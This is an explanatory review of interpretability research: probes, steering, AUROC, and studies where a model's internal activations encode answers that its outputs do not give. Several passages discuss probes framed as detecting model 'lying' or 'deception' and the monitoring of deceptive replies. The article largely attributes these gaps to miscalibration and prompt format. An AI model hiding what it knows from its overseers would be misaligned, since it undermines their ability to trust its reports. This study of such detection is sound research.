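# What to conclude when a model's internal representations and its behavior disagree

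## Two ways of measuring a model, and what counts as a disagreement

Researchers measure a large language model by the answers it gives and by the internal numbers it computes while producing them. The two measurements can disagree. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were valid, but the model answered YES every time. A simple classifier using the model's internal numbers separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones almost perfectly.

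Someone who saw only this model's answers would conclude that it cannot tell good logic from bad, but the classifier's score alone would lead them to the opposite conclusion. To choose between these conclusions, we need to know something about what each method measures.

### From text to a chosen token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the path from there. The model looks each token up in a table and gets a list of numbers, the token's embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model. In each layer an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward block transforms what has arrived, and both add their results to the list already there:

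new activation = old activation + attention output + feed-forward output

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position. Papers also call it a hidden state or a representation. It usually has several thousand entries, and we can think of it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by a second table to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If the vocabulary contained only YES and NO, with logits 3 and 1, the probability of YES would be e³/(e³ + e¹), or 0.88. The program then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding, or "temperature 0") or draws one at random according to the probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The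 program appends the token to the text and starts again.

The difference between the two logits, here 2, is the logit margin. When the program allows only YES or NO and decodes greedily, the sign of the margin determines the answer. Villuri and colleagues point out that this margin is a simple function of the final activation, u·h, where h is the activation, u is a fixed list of weights and the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". The model's answer therefore depends on the activation's position along one fixed direction, with the cut-off at zero. A researcher who trains a classifier on the model's activations can use a different direction, a different cut-off or an earlier layer.

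### Probes and differences in means

That classifier is a probe. As Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the method, the researcher runs the model on labeled examples, stores the activations, and trains a second, separate program to predict the label from them. The model itself does not change. Most probes are linear, and *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) gives the usual formula:

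p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1.

In a toy model whose activations have only two entries, three false statements produce (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 5), and three true ones produce (3, 1), (5, 3) and (7, 5). The second entry alone can't separate the two groups, because its values are 1, 3 and 5 in both. The first entry helps a little. But the first minus the second is always 0 for the false statements and 2 for the true ones, and a probe with w = (2, −2) and b = −2 uses this difference. It computes 10 − 6 − 2 = 2 for the true statement (5, 3), so p = 0.88, and 6 − 6 − 2 = −2 for the false statement (3, 3), so p = 0.12.

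A difference in means needs no training. The true statements average (5, 3) and the false ones average (3, 3), so subtracting gives the direction (2, 0). Scoring a statement along this direction means reading its first entry. The groups now overlap, with the false statements scoring 1, 3 and 5 and the true ones scoring 3, 5 and 7.

The probe does better because it uses the second entry to cancel the spread of points along the diagonal within each group, although the second entry carries no information about truth by itself. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) give the general rule in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. If both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, the best linear separator is the difference in means multiplied by the inverse of the within-group covariance, a table of how the entries vary together inside each group. This separator has the same direction as the difference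 in means only in special cases, such as when the spread is equal in every direction.

### AUROC and the false positive rate

Researchers mostly compare such scores using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The toy data contain nine pairs of one true and one false statement. Along the difference in means, the true statement scores higher in six pairs, ties in two and scores lower in one, which gives an AUROC of 7/9, or 0.78. With the probe, the true statement scores higher in all nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 1.0.

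AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. A model's logit margins can therefore rank valid conclusions well above invalid ones even when every margin is positive, in which case greedy decoding always produces YES.

To act on a score, a researcher has to choose a cut-off, and the cut-off will misclassify some cases. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases it classifies as positive. If a researcher reads the first entry of the toy activations and calls a statement true when that entry is 5 or above, two of the three true statements pass, but so does one of the three false ones, so the false positive rate is 33%. Raising the cut-off to 6 removes the false positive but catches only one true statement.

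For rare events, the false positive rate matters more than AUROC. Suppose one reply in a thousand is deceptive, and a detector catches 90% of those at a false positive rate of 1%. Over a million replies, it raises 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

### Steering

Reading leaves the model alone. Steering changes it while it runs, and the basic recipe, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives it, adds a multiple of some direction to the activation:

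h + αv

The direction v is very often a difference in means, and α sets the strength. In the toy model, adding (2, 0) to the false statement (3, 3) gives (5, 3), which is the activation of a true statement. A negative α pushes the activation the other way. A researcher can also remove a direction by setting the activation's component along it to zero, which turns (3, 3) into (0, 3). Every later layer then computes on the altered activation, and the researcher checks whether the output changes.

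Pushing (3, 3) just as far along the probe's direction moves it to about (4.4, 1.6). The probe's output there is 0.97, which is higher than after the difference-in-means push and higher than for any real true statement. But if the later layers of the toy model use only the first entry, the behavior changes less, because this push raises that entry by 1.4 and the difference in means raised it by 2. The rest of the push moves the activation to a spot where neither true nor false statements occur. In the three models that Sadeghi and Becker tested, the direction that read the concept best was never the one that steered it best, for either truthfulness or sentiment.

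The strength of an intervention also needs to be controlled, because a strong enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model's output. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at an equal side effect, which they measured as the average shift in next-token probabilities on neutral sentences. Without some such control, a direction can look effective only because it disrupts the model more.

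### What a behavioral test measures

A behavioral test uses only the model's outputs (answers, choices, refusals or written reasoning). It comes closer than any internal measurement can to what users will encounter. But the score depends on both the model and everything the tester has put around it.

The wording and layout of a prompt can change a model's measured accuracy. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites an extreme case in which formatting choices alone produced a spread of 76 points in accuracy. In Messing's own analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, four phrasings of the prompt moved accuracy only between 83.9% and 85.3%. The required answer format can also lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability. When Villuri and colleagues let a larger model reply freely to their logic questions,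 113 of 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO and were counted as errors.

A model's behavior also varies by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which studied refusals under different random seeds and temperatures, reports that a single run misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. The average flip rate between refusing and complying was 19.4% at temperature 1.0 and 7.8% even at temperature 0, where one might expect no flips.

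Open-ended replies also need a judge, usually another language model. On AILuminate, a benchmark of unsafe replies, Messing attributes 43.8% of the variance in the score to the panel of judges and less than 0.5% to prompt wording. Rewording the judge's own prompt can also change the verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges a reworded version of the same instructions, and the majority verdict changed on several of ten questions. The factor that matters most evidently depends on the test. A probe that disagrees with "the model's behavior" may disagree only with the result from one prompt, one random draw and one judge.

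### Present, readable, used, expressed

Four different things can be true of a piece of information inside a model, and most confusion about probes comes from sliding between them.

| The information is | Meaning | How researchers check |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The activations differ whenever the information does | Mathematical argument |
| Readable | A stated reader, usually a linear probe, can recover it | Train the reader, then test it on new examples |
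| Used | The model's later computation depends on it | Remove or change it and watch the output |
| Expressed | Someone who sees only the output can infer it | Behavioral test |

A model's activations nearly always contain the information a researcher is looking for, because whatever follows from the prompt is present in them in some form. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts lead to different activations at the last token, and that training does not undo this. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) adds that the activations determine the input text exactly, and that the hard part is computing it efficiently. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) had already concluded, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, that the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, contain just as much information about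 grammar as the original sentence does. This is because processing cannot add information and, if no two sentences share their activations, none gets lost.

Readability is a more useful notion, but it is relative to a reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in code. In principle it reveals the enemy's plans; to an analyst who cannot break the code it reveals nothing. They define the information that X carries about Y for a family V of permitted predictors as

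I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V is the lowest average prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, that any predictor in V can reach without X (the first term) or with it (the second). If V contains every possible function, this is the classical mutual information of Shannon's theory. If V contains only linear classifiers, it is roughly what a linear probe measures. Computation can increase it, as decoding the message does.

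A representation can contain information that no linear probe can read, so a failed linear probe does not show that the information is missing. For example, let a representation have two entries, with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) as positive cases and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) as negative ones. Checking whether the two signs match separates the groups. But both groups average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero, and every linear score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

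A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) could read from BERT's activations whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label. After they erased that information, BERT's word-prediction accuracy stayed at 94%. Erasing detailed part-of-speech information cut it from 94% to 12%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56%, so some of the drop came from general damage, but the rest is hard to explain unless BERT was using the part-of-speech information.

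The opposite mismatch also occurs. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count objects, then copied activations from its run on one image into its run on another, a technique called activation patching. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from image patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe read the count poorly, yet copying the activations flipped the answer. The study used one small model and synthetic images of squares and rectangles, but it is enough to show that a probe's accuracy can't be treated as a measure of how much the model's answer depends on the activations.

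A probe may also detect a property that is merely correlated with the one it is named after. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished three types of reasoning with 100% accuracy, entirely because of differences in task format. Probing studies therefore need controls.

Evidence of use also has limits. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate causal relevance from causal role, because an intervention can establish that the output depends on a component without establishing what the component does. They also note that when researchers delete some of a model's attention heads, later parts partly compensate, so an intervention that has no effect does not prove that the component was unused. Steering can show that adding a direction changes a model's behavior, but this is weaker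 than showing that the model relies on that direction when no one is steering it.

Finally, information can affect a model's internal computation without changing its answer. In the all-YES model, the validity of a conclusion shifts the logits, but never enough to change the token. The word "knows" obscures these distinctions. Villuri and colleagues at least define their terms. By their definition, a model knows a verdict to the degree that a linear reader can predict it from the activations, and expresses it to the degree that the answer reveals it.

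### Three kinds of disagreement

The most familiar kind of disagreement is between a probe and the model's answer. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compares querying, which ranks candidate answers by the probability the model gives them, with probing, which trains a classifier on the model's activations for the same question. When asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, the model they tested gave "yes" a high probability, but the probe classified "no" as more likely.

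A comparison like this has to use the same questions and the same metric, and papers do not always use the same metric. The probe on the all-YES model has an AUROC of 0.964 and the model has an accuracy of 50%, but AUROC measures ranking and accuracy measures decisions. With its cut-off fixed at p = 0.5, the probe's accuracy is 89.8%, so the disagreement remains, though it might have disappeared with a badly placed cut-off.

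Another kind of disagreement is between probing and steering. A direction may identify a property but fail to change it, or change behavior but identify little. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why this should not be surprising. Predicting refusals from a layer's activations supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, while changing refusals by altering those activations supports a claim about the effect of that alteration on the prompts tested. The first result is an association and the second is the effect of an intervention, so a mismatch refutes only the inference from one to the other. Many people have made that inference, since steering methods often reuse a probe's direction. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore treats reading and steering together as a strictly stronger test than either alone.

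The remaining kind of disagreement involves two models. A representational similarity score measures whether inputs that lie close together in one model's activations also lie close together in the other's. Models with a high score can still behave differently, because the score is computed only from the activations and not from what later layers do with them. For example, two models could both produce the same six toy activations from earlier, but one answers YES when the first entry is above 4 and the other answers YES when it is below 4. Their similarity score would be perfect, but they would give opposite answers to all six statements.

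Milder disagreements also occur in real models. Sadeghi and Becker translated directions from one model's activations into another's and compared each with the receiving model's own direction. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the translated probes kept more of their performance than the translated steering directions, though nine of the 12 were inconclusive by thresholds set in advance.

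## When a probe finds the right answer and the model gives the wrong one

Early papers on this kind of disagreement described it in terms of knowing and lying. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what language models know as opposed to what they say. Their method looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values, without using labels or the model's outputs. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, it was 4% more accurate on average than asking the models directly. A year later, Azaria and Mitchell titled their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*.

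One interpretation is that a model that gives a wrong answer often has the right one but does not output it. Later experiments trace much of the gap between probe and model, though not all of it, to more ordinary causes, such as a badly placed cut-off or a comparison between a probe trained on the task and a model that was not.

### Confident contradictions are rare

Liu and colleagues tested the lying interpretation on two very old models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using three datasets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions, here with one right and one wrong option) and CREAK (true and false factual claims). The probe was more accurate than the model's answers in every test, though sometimes by less than a percentage point.

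| Dataset | Model | Model's answer (%) | Probe (%) | Weighted average of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

These totals can't tell us whether the probe corrects errors that the model makes with confidence or merely does a little better where both are unsure. Liu and colleagues therefore compared, question by question, the probability that the model and the probe each gave to the right answer. They sorted the mismatches into three classes:

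- Confabulation: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- "Deception": the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The quotation marks are theirs, because a mismatch of this kind is necessary for lying but doesn't establish it.
- Heterogeneity: the model does better on some questions and the probe on others.

On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. Only CREAK produced a significant number of "deception" cases, and it produced many probe errors too. The models' accuracy on CREAK was close to guessing, and Liu and colleagues thought that a better prompt would probably change the results. The apparent deception on CREAK may therefore be due to a poor prompt.

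The probes were also better calibrated. A well-calibrated predictor is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%. The probes came close to this, while the models' answers did so only on SciQ. Casper, one of Liu and colleagues, suggested in a talk about the paper that the probes did better because they had learned from labeled examples of the task, while the models had seen none. When the team fine-tuned GPT2-XL on such examples, its answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe was still 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

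The last column of the table is a weighted average of the two probabilities, with the weight chosen by the team on 500 separate questions. This average did better than the probe in four of six cases. The output must therefore draw on some information that the linear probe misses, because averaging could not have helped if the probe already had access to everything behind the model's answer.

### Answers that the model ranks first but doesn't give

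Stronger evidence for unexpressed knowledge came from newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four such models reply freely and found that how well a probe detects errors depends heavily on which token it reads. In a reply like "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the probe works best when it reads "Hartford". On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a probe at that position distinguished Mistral-7B-Instruct's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a probe at the last token and 0.75 for the best score based on the model's output probabilities.

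They then drew 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick one. This changed accuracy little on questions the model usually answered correctly. But accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model was mostly wrong or had no stable preference. In those groups, the probe could distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, even though the model's sampling did not favor the right one.

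The same study gives a reason not to call this a general sense of truth. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely did better than the output logits alone. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea into a definition. Take a question, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and some method of scoring answers. Then

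K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations gives a higher average K than every score computed from its output probabilities. One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B produced these scores:

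| Candidate answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
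| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, but it gives all six a probability below 0.5, so the usual cut-off would reject every one. K measures ranking, so a perfect K does not mean the probe could have answered the question by itself.

Gekhman and colleagues ran this test on three models with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers per question. The probe's K was higher than that of the best output-based score in every setting, by 40% on average. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries.

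A shifted cut-off can't explain these results, because K only compares answers to the same question. The training advantage that Liu and colleagues found is harder to rule out. The probe learned from labeled answers to about 2,000 other questions, while the three output-based scores had no training. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output-based score, and a trained output-based score might have narrowed the gap.

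Most of this knowledge is hard to reach by sampling. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest out of 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the samples wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

Researchers have also found unexpressed knowledge without using a probe. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* reports that correct answers often appear among the tokens a model rates as likely, even when the model doesn't choose them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used behavioral tests to separate facts that a model has never stored from facts that it has stored but fails to recall. They concluded that frontier models had stored nearly all the facts tested, and that letting the models think before answering recovered many of the facts they had failed to recall. Google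 Research's summary of the study names Gemini 3 and GPT-5 among those models, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

### A worked example: the model that always answers YES

With factual questions, it is hard to tell where information is lost between the activations and the answer. The logic task from the previous section makes this easier. Villuri and colleagues used 30 proof structures, each written out in 20 topics, which gave 600 valid conclusions. They paired each with an invalid one that differed by a single edit, usually a reversal such as adding or removing "not". The model had to answer in one word, so the length or style of its answer could not reveal whether it was right. They trained the probe on 29 of the structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every structure.

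The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, always answered YES, although the probe reached an AUROC of 0.964. But the model's logit margin reached an AUROC of 0.887 without any probe or training, so most of the information the probe could read had reached the output scores.

The model still said YES every time because even the invalid conclusions with the lowest margins had margins above 0. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above 0. Villuri and colleagues replaced the rule "answer YES if the margin is above 0" with "answer YES if the margin is above τ". They chose τ using 29 structures, which gave a value of about 2.93, and applied it to the thirtieth. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting τ to the median margin worked just as well and requires no labeled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

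Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUROC of the margin hardly changed (0.880 to 0.893), and the questions stayed in much the same order by margin (rank correlation 0.79). The examples had therefore mostly shifted the model's scores, though someone who looked only at the answers might think the model had learned some logic. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, which suggests that the extra text added computation that a new cut-off cannot supply.

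These results can be explained without assuming that the model intends to hide the answer. The margins already averaged 2.6 standard deviations above zero in the base version of the model, before the training that teaches chatbots to be agreeable, so they did not originate in that training.

The size of the offset also depends on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. Across the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93 (−1 would be a perfectly consistent decline). The models' ability to rank the conclusions varied far less. So in this task, much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from shifts in the cut-off.

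### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use this case to derive a diagnostic test for any model whose yes-or-no answers are no better than chance. The test compares the AUROC of the logit margin with that of a probe.

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | A new cut-off or a few worked examples |
| Concealed | near 0.5 | high | Access to the activations |
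| Absent | low | low | Nothing that a linear reader can offer |

The all-YES model is mostly miscalibrated. Only the difference of 0.076 between its probe and its margin requires access to the activations to recover.

To check that the method doesn't find hidden answers everywhere, Villuri and colleagues built a second task in which an ant makes a series of moves on a grid and the model has to say whether a proposed final position is correct. The wrong positions are the true end points of other paths, so the proposed position alone doesn't reveal the answer, and a probe that saw only this position scored exactly 0.500. The model always answered YES. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to chance. On paths of two or three moves, they scored 0.587 and 0.704.

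On the easy paths, the margin carries less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, compared with more than four fifths on the logic task. The claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the logits holds for the logic task, but it may not hold where the model can only partly do the computation.

The logic task also needed a control of this kind, because an invalid conclusion may sound less plausible. When the model saw the conclusion without its premises, a probe on its activations still reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. The difference was much greater when the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles swapped, with the probe reaching 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. So the validity probe picks up both logic and plausibility, and the swapped sentences are the best evidence that it picks up logic.

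Larger models of the same family no longer had the cut-off problem, but other failures appeared.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reply, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Choice restricted to YES or NO, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Logit margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Margin with fitted cut-off, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

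The 8B model scores lower on logic than the 4B model when judged by its free replies, because 113 of those replies contained neither YES nor NO. It was right in 93.7% of the others, and its margins and activations were as informative as the 4B model's.

A stranger failure occurred when the model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. In one ordering of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair of valid and invalid conclusions the wrong way round. The margin still separated the two kinds of conclusion, but the model attached them to the wrong letters. Changing the cut-off can't fix a reversed ranking, and none of the three diagnoses describes this failure.

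The probe was still slightly more accurate than the larger models. With the 4B model, the probe was right on 95.0% of all questions and the model on 93.2%, and the probe gave the correct verdict on 63.4% of the 82 questions the model got wrong. The experiments used synthetic English problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues also didn't change the activations to test whether the offset arises where they think it does.

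### When the wording of an answer gives the error away

Most studies of hidden knowledge let the model write freely, so a probe can detect features of the text other than its correctness. Villuri and colleagues had their models write conclusions instead of judging them, and compared probes with ten visible features of the text, such as its length, format and completeness. Two stronger language models judged which conclusions were correct. On problems unlike those used for training, the visible features predicted the correctness of the 4B model's conclusions with an AUROC of 0.947 under a strict standard and 0.970 under a lenient one, while the probes reached 0.818 and 0.837. The visible features did better because these models tended to fail by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions.

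Labeling conclusions by keyword match made the problem worse. It marked 15.7% of conclusions correct, compared with 5.5% under strict judging. With the keyword labels, the probes scored 0.856 and the visible features scored 0.870. A keyword match depends partly on how the text looks, so a probe that picks up on the text's appearance will seem to detect correctness, even on new problems.

Such an experiment can't show whether the activations contain anything more. The result also doesn't necessarily apply to questions with short answers, since a reply to a trivia question is often just a name, which has little style for a classifier to use. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a classifier with 202 features of the question and answer text was barely better than chance at predicting whether the model's second answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.585. Features that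 reveal an error in one task may be useless in another, so each study has to check them on its own task.

Reading the activations before the model has stated an answer removes some of these clues. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) takes replies that had not stated an answer within 48 tokens and uses the activations up to that point to predict whether the eventual answer will be right. The AUROC was 0.758, with only 45 wrong answers in the test. But answers to long prompts and deep proofs are wrong more often, so a probe might be detecting the difficulty of the question. Villuri and colleagues found this in their writing task, where, before the answer began, four measures of difficulty beat every probe on new kinds of problems.

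If a probe detects how difficult a question is, another model's activations should work nearly as well as the model's own. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of similar size. They trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations on the question or another model's. Over full test sets, both kinds of probe did about equally well, with small exceptions on factual questions. But the models were right or wrong together on 75 to 80% of the questions, so a probe could do well by predicting the other model's success instead.

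They therefore looked separately at the questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none in mathematics. A model's activations seem to carry some private information about which facts it can retrieve, though much less than the accuracy of an ordinary probe would suggest.

### What "truth" probes read

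These probes may mostly detect retrieval. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored information, not whether the result is true. For example, a model that has stored nothing about an obscure person may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with a guess such as Portland. If it completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with Chicago, it is drawing on a strong association, even though the answer is wrong.

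To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the attention from the name to the rest of the prompt and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If they changed by more than the average for correct answers, the error counted as associated with the subject, and otherwise as unassociated. They then tested how well several methods could tell each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B:

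| Method | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The method in the bottom row uses only the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, so it needs no access to the model. It detects unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do. It is useless for associated errors, where the best probe is weak but better than chance.

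Associated errors made up 16% of this model's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects. A detector that does very well on a test full of obscure names will therefore do worse on the subjects people ask about most. The same difference appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse instead of giving false answers. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but it also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to errors of that kind.

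Some of the resemblance between associated errors and correct answers comes from the sorting itself, which selects errors that depend strongly on the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to measurements the sorting does not use. In the later layers, for example, the activations for unassociated errors stay clustered, while those for associated errors spread out as they do for correct answers.

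The recall account also fits an earlier result from Orgad and colleagues. They trained probes to predict, from a single answer, how the model would behave over 30 samples. The probes could identify questions on which the answers would vary widely, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 in four models. The AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model would keep repeating the same wrong answer, as it should when it has a strong false association.

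The Volvo question looks like a counterexample, because the probe ranked Volvo higher even though B58 is strongly associated with BMW. A difference in training may explain this. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so the subject's popularity was the same for both and could not help the probe tell them apart. The probes in the table above were trained on answers to different questions, where popularity is an easy shortcut. Neither study tests this explanation, but it suggests that different "truth probes" measure rather different things.

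Even a single probe may use different evidence for different questions. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 12 models to detect false answers, then blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question. They called an answer question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't. For answer-anchored answers, the prediction stayed mostly the same even when they removed the question entirely and gave the model only its own answer to read.

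Question-anchored cases were more common for popular subjects, and the models answered them more accurately. Answer-anchored cases tended to involve obscure facts. This fits part of the recall account, in which the signal comes through the link between question and answer when the model has stored something about the subject. When little is stored, the probe can still use information in the answer itself. The cases are sorted by whether the probe's classification changes, so the sorting describes the probe at least as much as the model.

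Luo and colleagues applied this distinction by adjusting the attention from answer to question according to the predicted pathway. This raised the AUROC for Llama-3-8B from 0.887 to 0.940 on one dataset and from 0.702 to 0.791 on another. They did not report results separately for associated errors, where an improvement would matter most.

### Questions that contradict common sense

The disagreements so far mostly concern stored facts. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) studied questions whose answer depends on the prompt. A prompt might include a description of a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer and a question about the effect of smoking. On 80 such questions, a probe recovered the prompt-supported answer at least 96.9% of the time in each of eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' yes-or-no answers were right 35 to 52.5% of the time and did not improve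 with model size.

Ding and Zhang found that a 7B model's score depended heavily on the answer format. It scored 0.263 when asked for a plain Yes or No, and 0.988 when asked to choose between two options, A and B, that stated the two possible directions of cause and effect. A shifted cut-off between Yes and No can't fully explain the low score, because rescaling and shifting the Yes and No probabilities left most of the failure in place. Asking the model to reason step by step helped much more.

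They also tested whether the model uses the direction that separates the two answers. Removing it reduced the difference between the model's outputs on paired questions with opposite answers by 96.3%, while removing a random direction had no clear effect. But moving the activation along that direction did not reliably change the answer. Copying the entire activation from a matching question that agreed with common sense corrected 57% of the wrong answers. This last result is weaker than it sounds because the copy took place in layer 27 of a model with 28 layers, which is close to copying the other question's answer.

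The probe's high score should also carry less weight because, according to Ding and Zhang, the property it predicts was partly mixed up with the format of the question. When they applied a probe trained on one wording to another, its accuracy averaged only 67%. They then built a stricter set of questions that separated causes from correlations. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, also answered these correctly in plain Yes or No, so for them the disagreement disappeared. It even reversed in one variant, where a probe trained without two of the question types was right 8.3% of the time on one of them, while the plain answers were all correct.

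## When a direction can be read but does not steer, and the reverse

Ding and Zhang could read the right answer along one direction in a model's activations, but pushing the activations along that direction did not reliably produce the right answer. Other researchers have found the same mismatch in quite different tasks. We can show how it can arise by adding a third entry to every activation in the toy model from the first section. This entry equals 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and no later layer uses it. A probe that reads the entry has an AUROC of 1.0, but adding to the entry does not change the output.

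A real activation has thousands of entries, which leaves a lot of room for directions that can be read but do not steer. Training rewards a probe only for separating two classes. If one direction separates them perfectly, so do countless others, because tilting it slightly usually leaves the separation perfect. The probe's training doesn't favor the directions that later layers respond to.

### Invented countries and clean JSON

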